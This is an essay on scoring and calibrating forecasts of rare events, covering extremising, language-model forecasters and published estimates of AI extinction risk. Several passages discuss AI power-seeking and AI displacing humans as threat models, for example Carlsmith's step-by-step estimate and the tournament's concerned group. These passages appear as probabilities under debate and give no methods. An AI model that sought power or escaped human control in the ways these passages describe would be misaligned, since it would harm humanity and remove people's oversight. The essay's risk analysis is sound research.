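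Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they warn against trusting a forecaster's small probabilities because of a good overall score. F makes no errors in the thought experiment, but if F's other forecasts were off by just 0.1 percentage points, the added penalty would be about 0.000001 per forecast, three times F's expected lead by the Brier score. G would then have the better expected score despite exaggerating every small risk. An average over all questions shows very little about the rare ones, so analysts need to examine those separately.

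### When the true chance is one in a million

G exaggerates only mildly, since the true chances average half of what G says. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe two forecasters, one of whom puts a risk at 1% and the other puts the same risk at one in a million. An error that large is easier to detect than G's if there are comparable cases.

Suppose the true chance is one in a million. In 300 cases there will almost certainly be no event, and that record will be evidence against the forecast of 1%. The logarithmic score gives the same result. The forecast of one in a million scores better by about 0.01 per case, or 3 in total, which means it made the observed record about 20 times as probable as the forecast of 1% did.

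If a record contains no events, the lowest forecast always scores best, so only the size of its lead counts as evidence.

Smaller exaggerations take much longer to expose:

| Forecast to be rejected | Event-free cases needed | Chance of getting them if the truth is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 74% |

If the true risk is one in a million, a forecast of one in 10,000 is a hundred times too high, but it would take about 30,000 event-free cases to count against it, compared with 300 for a forecast of 1%. No record of manageable length can show that a risk is as low as one in a million, because the upper bound on the risk falls that far only after three million event-free cases.

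### Comparable, independent and resolved cases

Three hundred comparable, independent and resolved cases can be hard to collect. A flood agency with weekly records for 100 rivers over 300 weeks has 30,000 forecasts. If no river flooded in that time, applying the 3/*n* rule as though every forecast were independent would put the weekly chance for each river below one in 10,000. But if the same storms would flood all the rivers together, the agency has only 300 independent cases, and the bound is 1%.

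Redefining the event does not remove the problem. A forecast for a large region is less informative, but one for a small area concerns a much rarer event. Ebert and Milne call this the scope challenge. If each of 100 slopes has an independent 1% chance of an avalanche tomorrow, the chance of at least one avalanche is 63%. A service that forecasts for the whole region will soon have plenty of avalanches to check its forecasts against, but those checks won't show whether it can tell which slope is dangerous.

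Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement, because no formula can do it. Adding safer cases to a record lowers the 3/*n* bound but provides no evidence about the dangerous ones. Time is also a constraint. A forecast for the end of the century adds nothing to a track record until then, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true. Forecasters can build a record faster on short-term questions, but it tests their smallest probabilities only if hundreds or thousands of those questions concern very unlikely events.

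## Recalibrating and combining human and machine judgement

When there are too few comparable cases to calculate a frequency, people have to judge the probability. Analysts try to improve these judgements by changing how they ask for them, recalibrating them, or pooling several people's forecasts. Recalibration and pooling have improved many ordinary forecasts, but for probabilities close to zero the usual methods can make a forecast much worse.

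### How people misjudge small chances

People usually treat a very small chance as zero, but they tend to exaggerate it once someone asks them to think about it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), a post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking about the probability changes the answer.

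Both errors appear in real forecasts. The Good Judgment Project collected forecasts of world events for tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Using its data, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) note in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* that forecasters several times gave a 0% chance to something that then happened. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review evidence of the opposite error, in which people overestimate the chances of rare events, underestimate those of very likely ones, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

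Some of the exaggeration comes from the scale. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster can be at most one percentage point too low but may be many points too high. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 11%, their average is 2%, twice the true figure, while the median is still 1%. Baron and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Han and Budescu, call this an end-of-scale effect and also suggest that forecasters move their estimates towards 50% when they feel they lack information.

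Forecasters can also be too sure that something won't happen. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Overconfidence averaged only about 3%, but was greatest in the most confident forecasts. An hour of training roughly halved it over the following year, and training combined with teamwork cut it to 1%. Small probabilities can be too high or too low, so no single correction works for all of them.

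### Asking for small probabilities

The answer scale limits which probabilities people can report. Someone who believes that a risk is 1 in 10,000 but must answer in whole percentages can choose only 0%, which rules the event out, or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Even when they can give any number, people prefer round ones. Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters seemed most comfortable with multiples of 5%, although they made finer distinctions close to zero.

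The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris propose asking people whether an event is more or less likely than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning. Psychologists use similar comparisons to measure how strong a sensation is. In 2023 the institute was still testing such methods and gave no figures for how much they change people's answers. It planned to check whether forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known.

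In a comment on the post, Stan Pinsent suggested asking forecasters for odds such as "1 in 5,000", which may feel more natural than 0.02%. They could also choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the risk from all biological threats at 1% and the risk from natural pandemics at 0.8% is implying that natural pandemics make up 80% of the total, and may want to revise one of the figures.

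How much these methods matter depends on whether forecasters tend to overstate or understate risks. Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower figure as the higher one. Pinsent replied with a hunch that people who believe 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about such small numbers. If he is right, the stated risks are already too high, and raising them would add to the error. The institute's planned simulations could test this.

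### Recalibrating economists' forecasts

An analyst can correct the answers instead of changing the question. Han and Budescu did this with forecasts of inflation, economic growth and unemployment that 99 experts made between 2001 and 2017 for the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each expert divided 100% probability among ranges, such as inflation between 2.0% and 2.4%.

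For a yes-or-no event, their correction raises the odds to a power *γ*. A *γ* above 1 extremises the forecast, moving it away from 50% and towards 0 or 1, while a *γ* below 1 moves it towards 50%. With *C* ranges instead of two outcomes, the correction changes a probability *P* to *P*′ as follows:

(*C* − 1) × *P*′/(1 − *P*′) = ((*C* − 1) × *P*/(1 − *P*))^*γ*

A probability of 1/*C* now stays the same, and all others move towards or away from it. Han and Budescu applied the formula to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that inflation would be below 2.5%.

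Han and Budescu first chose the best *γ* for each forecast after the outcome was known. This cut the Brier score, adapted for ordered ranges, by an average of 45% to 57%, depending on the indicator. But these gains were almost guaranteed, since *γ* = 1 would have left any forecast unchanged. They recognise the problem and describe the results as a proof of concept.

For a fairer test, they took the *γ* that would have worked best for an earlier round's average forecast and applied it to the next round. The table gives the average Brier scores before and after this correction, and lower scores are better.

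| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction cut the scores of current-year forecasts by about a third and improved 79% of them. At longer ranges it made nearly every score worse. One likely reason is that an analyst must wait for outcomes before estimating *γ*, so a correction for forecasts five years ahead has to come from forecasts at least five years old. The economy may have changed since then.

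Han and Budescu did not split the scores into miscalibration and resolution, so their results do not show whether discrimination changed. It could have changed because *γ* differed between years, so a forecast that started below one from another year could end up above it.

The correction can also shift a whole distribution up or down. In one example, an expert gave inflation a 65% chance of being in the lowest five of nine ranges. With *γ* = 0.62, the correction reduced this to 40%, because the formula pulls cumulative probabilities towards 1/9 instead of 1/2. This raised the inflation forecast, and the score improved because inflation turned out to be in the sixth range. Some of the gain for current-year forecasts may therefore have come from removing a recent bias in the forecast values rather than from adjusting the experts' confidence.

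### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Pooling several people's forecasts can improve discrimination, but the average of their probabilities is generally miscalibrated, even if every one of them is calibrated.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example that can be read as two forecasters who each see a different clue. Each gives the event a 75% chance if their clue is favourable and 25% if it is not, and the four combinations of clues are equally common. The event always happens when both clues are favourable, never when both are unfavourable, and half the time when they conflict.

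| Forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 25% and 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 100% |

Each forecaster is calibrated. When the first says 25%, the second is equally likely to say 25% or 75%. The event never happens when both say 25% and happens half the time when the second says 75%, so it happens on 25% of these occasions overall. Their average is not calibrated, because neither forecaster knows how often the other's clue agrees. It still discriminates better than either forecaster alone, with an AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.75. Extremising the average from 25% to 0% and from 75% to 100% would leave the AUC at 0.875 and improve the Brier score from 0.156 to 0.125.

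This happens whenever two calibrated forecasters disagree. Let their forecasts be *s*₁ and *s*₂, with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂ and an average of *m*. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's variance, so the covariance of *m* with the outcome is (*V*₁ + *V*₂)/2. The variance of *m* is smaller than this by a quarter of the average of (*s*₁ − *s*₂)². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the best straight line through the outcomes plotted against *m*:

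slope = 1 + average of (*s*₁ − *s*₂)² / (4 × variance of *m*)

Calibrated forecasts have a slope of 1. Any disagreement makes the slope steeper, which means the event's frequency varies more than the average forecast does. The slope in the example is 2, so the average is too close to the base rate, which is 50% here but may be far lower for a disaster.

### When extremising helps and when it harms

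How far to extremise depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence is separate. Suppose that two forecasters start from the same base rate and then each see different evidence, and that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is given. Bayes' theorem then gives

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / base-rate odds

The division is necessary because both forecasts already include the base rate. If the base rate is 50%, its odds are 1, and the combined odds are the product of the two forecasters' odds. Two forecasters who both say 70% each have odds of 7 to 3, so their combined odds are 49 to 9, or 84%. Doubling the log-odds of their average, a common form of extremising, gives the same figure. But if both forecasters read the same report, the second forecast adds no information, and the combined forecast should still be 70%.

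| Base rate | Both forecasters say | After doubling the log-odds | Right answer if evidence is separate | Right answer if evidence is the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.2% | 55% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Extremising does the most damage when forecasts are near zero. If both forecasters say 1% because they read the same report, and the report is right, extremising lowers their forecast to about 1 in 10,000. This worsens the expected logarithmic score by 64% but the expected Brier score by only 1%, so an analyst who checks only the Brier score would hardly notice. A town that should protect itself against any risk above 0.5% would stop protecting itself because of the lower forecast. If the report was biased and the true chance is 5%, extremising turns a forecast five times too low into one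 about 500 times too low.

For rare events, extremising can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. If the base rate is 1% and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 10%, each has found strong evidence for the event, and together their evidence makes it more likely than not. But extremising moves probabilities away from 50%, so it lowers the 10% forecast to 1.2%.

Platt scaling can avoid this error because it has an intercept as well as a slope, which lets it push forecasts away from the base rate rather than from 50%. With the 1% base rate, a slope of 2 and an intercept of 4.6 give the right answers when the forecasts rest on separate evidence. But an analyst would have to estimate both from past pooled forecasts, which may include very few events.

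Extremising has nevertheless worked well in tournaments. According to Han and Budescu, a 2014 study of more than 2,000 Good Judgment Project forecasters found that extremising improved pooled forecasts and that the best *γ* was generally above 1. The individual forecasters were slightly overconfident, so the pool's excess caution probably came from averaging. Baron and colleagues found that experts' forecasts needed less extremising than other people's, which is expected if each expert already had more of the relevant information. Medians also needed less extremising than averages. A *γ* that suits a whole tournament may still be wrong for its rarest events, where the same multiplication changes the probability by the largest factor.

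### What rounding shows about small probabilities

Extremising assumes that forecasters' exact numbers carry information. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made on 288 questions. They divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each question. Some of the bins matched the verbal categories that US intelligence analysts use, such as "unlikely" or "very likely".

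| Rounding | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal bins | 29% | 521% |
| Three equal bins | 11% | 220% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.8% | 38% |
| Seven unequal bins, narrower at the ends (2015 US guidance) | 0.7% | 6.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in an earlier year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their original scores were so low. If a forecaster says 1% and the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, multiplies the error by about 50, but only to 0.005.

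Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of a bin can also harm calibration. If most forecasts in the lowest bin are 1% or 2%, changing them all to 7% makes them too high on average, even if the differences between them meant nothing. Friedman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the average forecast in each bin instead of the midpoint. The losses were smaller for most groups but still statistically significant, which is better evidence that the fine distinctions were informative.

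The effect of rounding small probabilities depends on how small they are. Rounding every forecast between 0% and 14% to the midpoint made the typical question's score 25% worse for forecasters as a whole and 79% worse for superforecasters. But rounding forecasts between 0% and 5% to 2.5% improved the typical score for forecasters as a whole by 3.6%. Friedman and colleagues think this rounding guarded against overconfidence. For superforecasters, it made the typical score only 0.4% worse, although the average loss was 27%.

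Small differences between forecasts of 5% or less were somewhat informative in the last two weeks before a question closed. Rounding these forecasts to the 2015 bins made the typical score 27% worse, but they were the easiest forecasts in the data, and their typical score before rounding was only 0.0007.

The study therefore supports distinguishing 2% from 10%, but not 0.1% from 1%. The Brier score is also a poor test of the second distinction, because errors at such low probabilities hardly change it. The results provide little evidence about forecasts of distant events, since people made these forecasts an average of 72 days before the outcome.

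### Language models as forecasters

Language models make some of the same errors as people. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising model then looks for evidence to settle their disagreements. Alur, Stadie and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%, for example by saying 60% when the true chance is 85%. The system therefore ends with Platt scaling, which they show is a general form of extremising. On ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, the system's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of human superforecasters.

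Extremising by a fixed amount does not always help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that multiplying the log-odds of averaged language-model forecasts by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Since this correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, the whole loss came from miscalibration. The correction is also proportionally much larger near zero, lowering 30% to 19% but 1% to 0.035%.

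The correction also made the forecasts less consistent. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the total is 110%, and multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises it to 117%. The study's measure of this kind of error rose by 61%.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found an error that extremising would not fix. They gave models experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, using a set of hypotheses of which half were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. This was mainly because their probabilities were too low. Extremising would have added to that error by pushing forecasts below 50% even lower.

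Igoe and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Telling the models to start from a 50% chance improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse.
- Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of specially trained models and left discrimination unchanged.
- Training a smaller open model to minimise a proper score improved both. The best version had an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177.

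A model trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third kept its calibration but not its discrimination. Its probabilities were about right overall, but they did not distinguish true hypotheses from false ones in the new area. Half of the hypotheses were true, so the results provide little evidence of how well either property would carry over to rare events.

Errors can also differ between kinds of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. The researchers used Platt scaling with a separate intercept for each source, which can change the order of forecasts from different sources but not the order within a source. They warn that their historical results may be too favourable, because forecasts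 of the same question could appear in both the fitting and the test data.

Combining two forecasters seems to help more than recalibrating one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared individual language models, recalibrated with Platt scaling, to weighted averages of pairs of forecasters. In most of the 16 comparisons, the best pair had a better Brier score than the best recalibrated model.

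*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a similar result for 4,974 questions that already had probabilities from an outside source. Recalibrating those probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic regression. A method that also used a language model's forecasts scored 0.0732, about 3% better, although the researchers had used these questions for development.

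Alur and colleagues likewise found that their system did slightly worse than prediction markets on 1,610 questions, but that combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone. When they had a language model combine several forecasts into one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average.

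## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

Most published probabilities of human extinction from AI are medians of people's judgements. The estimates range from less than 1% to 20% or more, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they answered different questions. Some questions concern extinction, others any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and some have no deadline.

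### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks.

According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

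| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

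Months of argument changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar warns against giving these results much weight, because the superforecasters outscored the experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small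 community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* raise two further doubts. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

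The answer scale may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

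### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Existential catastrophe included both extinction and a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is weak evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

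The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Their forecasts for a cluster of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were also similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and about what would follow. The concerned group expected this by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

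### Surveys since 2024

AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in December 2024 how likely it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double if a small share of respondents move from 5% to 10%.

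AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, of whom about 10% replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results only in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because they now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts sampled.

Wording also affected the answers. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, points out that researchers in the 2023 round gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, but 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of AI. These answers are inconsistent because the second outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely.

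AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it assigned the versions at random, so these answers came from different people, who did not necessarily contradict themselves. AI Impacts treats the versions as a check on robustness, and all of them had medians of 5% or 10%. Dickens is still right that both medians cannot be correct. Changing the wording doubled the estimate, which is a large effect but small compared with the eightfold gap between the tournament's two groups.

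The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's results for May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the chances were 0.08% and 1%, respectively.

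Milder definitions of catastrophe can produce much higher estimates. In a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if its losses passed $100 billion.

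Individual estimates get the most publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance at only 1.1% by 2050.

### How accurate the tournament's forecasters have been

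By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. These 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how well the forecasters did.

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

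But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. A "no change" rule does well on such questions for the same reason that always forecasting "no tornado" did well in 1884, but it would give no warning of a disaster. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

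Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
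| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Nobody can therefore yet use the tournament's track records to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Accuracy may still be relevant to judging such risks, but a correlation is hard to detect with only 38 questions, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

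### Why the benchmark surprises do not supply a correction

Forecasters understated AI progress, but that is not enough to conclude that they also understate AI risk. Four results are far too few for a calibration curve, which needs many forecasts at each stated probability.

Progress was faster than the forecasters expected in all four cases, which counts against them. A low probability for the actual outcome isn't by itself a sign of miscalibration, because a forecaster who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges will always have given the outcome a 10% chance.

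The four results are weaker evidence than they look because they share a cause. When language models improve faster than expected, they do better on many tests at once. If the results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 3 in 100,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal the lowest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65 if they are independent, but only about 4 if they are as closely linked as possible.

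Forecasters overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected companies to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they did.

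An analyst might nevertheless want to correct the superforecasters' AI forecasts, and decide that their average of 9.7% should have been about 25%, like the experts'. Multiplying the odds by three would do this, and would also raise the forecast chance of extinction from 0.38% to about 1.1%. Halving the log-odds, which pulls every forecast towards 50%, would correct the average equally well but raise the chance of extinction to 5.8%. The benchmark results fit both corrections equally well. As with bias corrections for storms, the corrected forecast for the extreme case depends on a curve that has been tested only on ordinary cases.

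A more basic problem is that the benchmarks bear mainly on whether AI will become powerful enough to cause extinction, and less on whether it would then kill nearly everyone. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even if both groups became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their medians would still differ by a factor of six.

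Faster progress could also make the second step more likely by leaving less time to prepare. The institute's 2026 panel gave this reason for its higher estimates under rapid progress. But the fivefold difference between 2% and 10% is a judgement that nobody has checked.

### What ten years without extinction would show

A record without extinction says almost nothing about which of the tournament's two groups was right. Suppose the risk is the same every year from 2022 to 2100. If the total is 3%, the chance of surviving any ten years is 0.97^(10/78), or 99.61%. If it is 0.38%, the chance is 0.9962^(10/78), or 99.95%. Dividing one by the other gives

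0.9995 / 0.9961 ≈ 1.003

Ten years of survival therefore shift the odds towards the lower estimate by about 0.3%. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 50.1%. Surviving to 2100 would shift the odds by only 2.7%.

The forecasters put most of the risk after 2030, so the early years are even less informative than they would be if the risk were constant. The experts gave extinction by 2030 a 0.02% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.0001%, so surviving until then would shift the odds by about 0.02%.

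### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts. But they argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do to those who disagree, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only by past frequencies, a theory, or a track record.

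#### No reference class

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely humans are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can reply that governments have to plan for other threats with hardly any precedents, such as nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference is one of degree and that analysts always rely on intuition to choose a reference class.

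In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group reasoned from species that met a more intelligent one, the sceptics reasoned from the usual pace of change, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. This suggests that estimates depend heavily on the choice of reference class. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that this problem affects personal probabilities as well as observed frequencies. A forecaster who calls an estimate a degree of belief must still decide what kind of event it concerns. No observed frequency can therefore settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, but past cases may still be informative.

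#### No theory

Scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact without having seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can model how frequency falls with size, and can use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing similar exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government.

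One way to estimate the risk is to break it into steps. Hadshar quotes an analysis by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause damage on the order of $1 trillion. He gave a 65% chance that suitable systems would be feasible, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and 65% that some would then seek power harmfully. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and multiplying them gives about 14%.

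Such a breakdown lets critics see where they disagree, but it does not replace a theory, because every number in it is a judgement. Lowering all four by 20 percentage points would give a result of 2%, and raising them all by 20 points would give 43%. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration also distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight.

#### No measurable track record

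Without frequencies or a theory to base a forecast on, people can only trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we would not believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to aliens. They add that rare events provide too little evidence to judge a forecaster's skill, and that forecasts for 2100 take too long to check.

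Detecting exaggerated small risks takes far fewer forecasts when forecasters answer the same questions, so the claim that nobody can detect them goes too far. But those questions must concern comparable rare events, and there are none comparable to extinction from AI.

Some forecasters think that people who repeatedly misjudge AI progress deserve less trust on AI risk. This is reasonable in principle, but the tournament's results so far show no relationship between short-term accuracy and risk estimates.

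Reciprocal scoring was meant to solve the problem of long delays. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They argue that it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and forecasters have no easier way to predict one another's answers. The tournament's medians are now public, so future participants could start from those, and agreement might then grow without any new evidence.

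The Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that such estimates cannot be wrong. Neither survival nor extinction would refute an estimate of 30%. But the same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, which analysts can test only together with many other forecasts.

#### Likely inflation

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment.

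The tournament gives this some support, since effective altruists were much more common among its experts than among its superforecasters. But selection can also work in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may raise people's estimates, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Dickens, who puts existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, suspects that people with very low estimates do not understand the problem.

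Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% will lead uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range. This is the weakest part of their argument. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by forecasting about 0.5%, the average of the two, which is also the right probability given those beliefs. Also, nobody would be left to impose the penalty after an extinction. Dickens quotes a comment that some users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, have joked about betting low on extinction for this reason.

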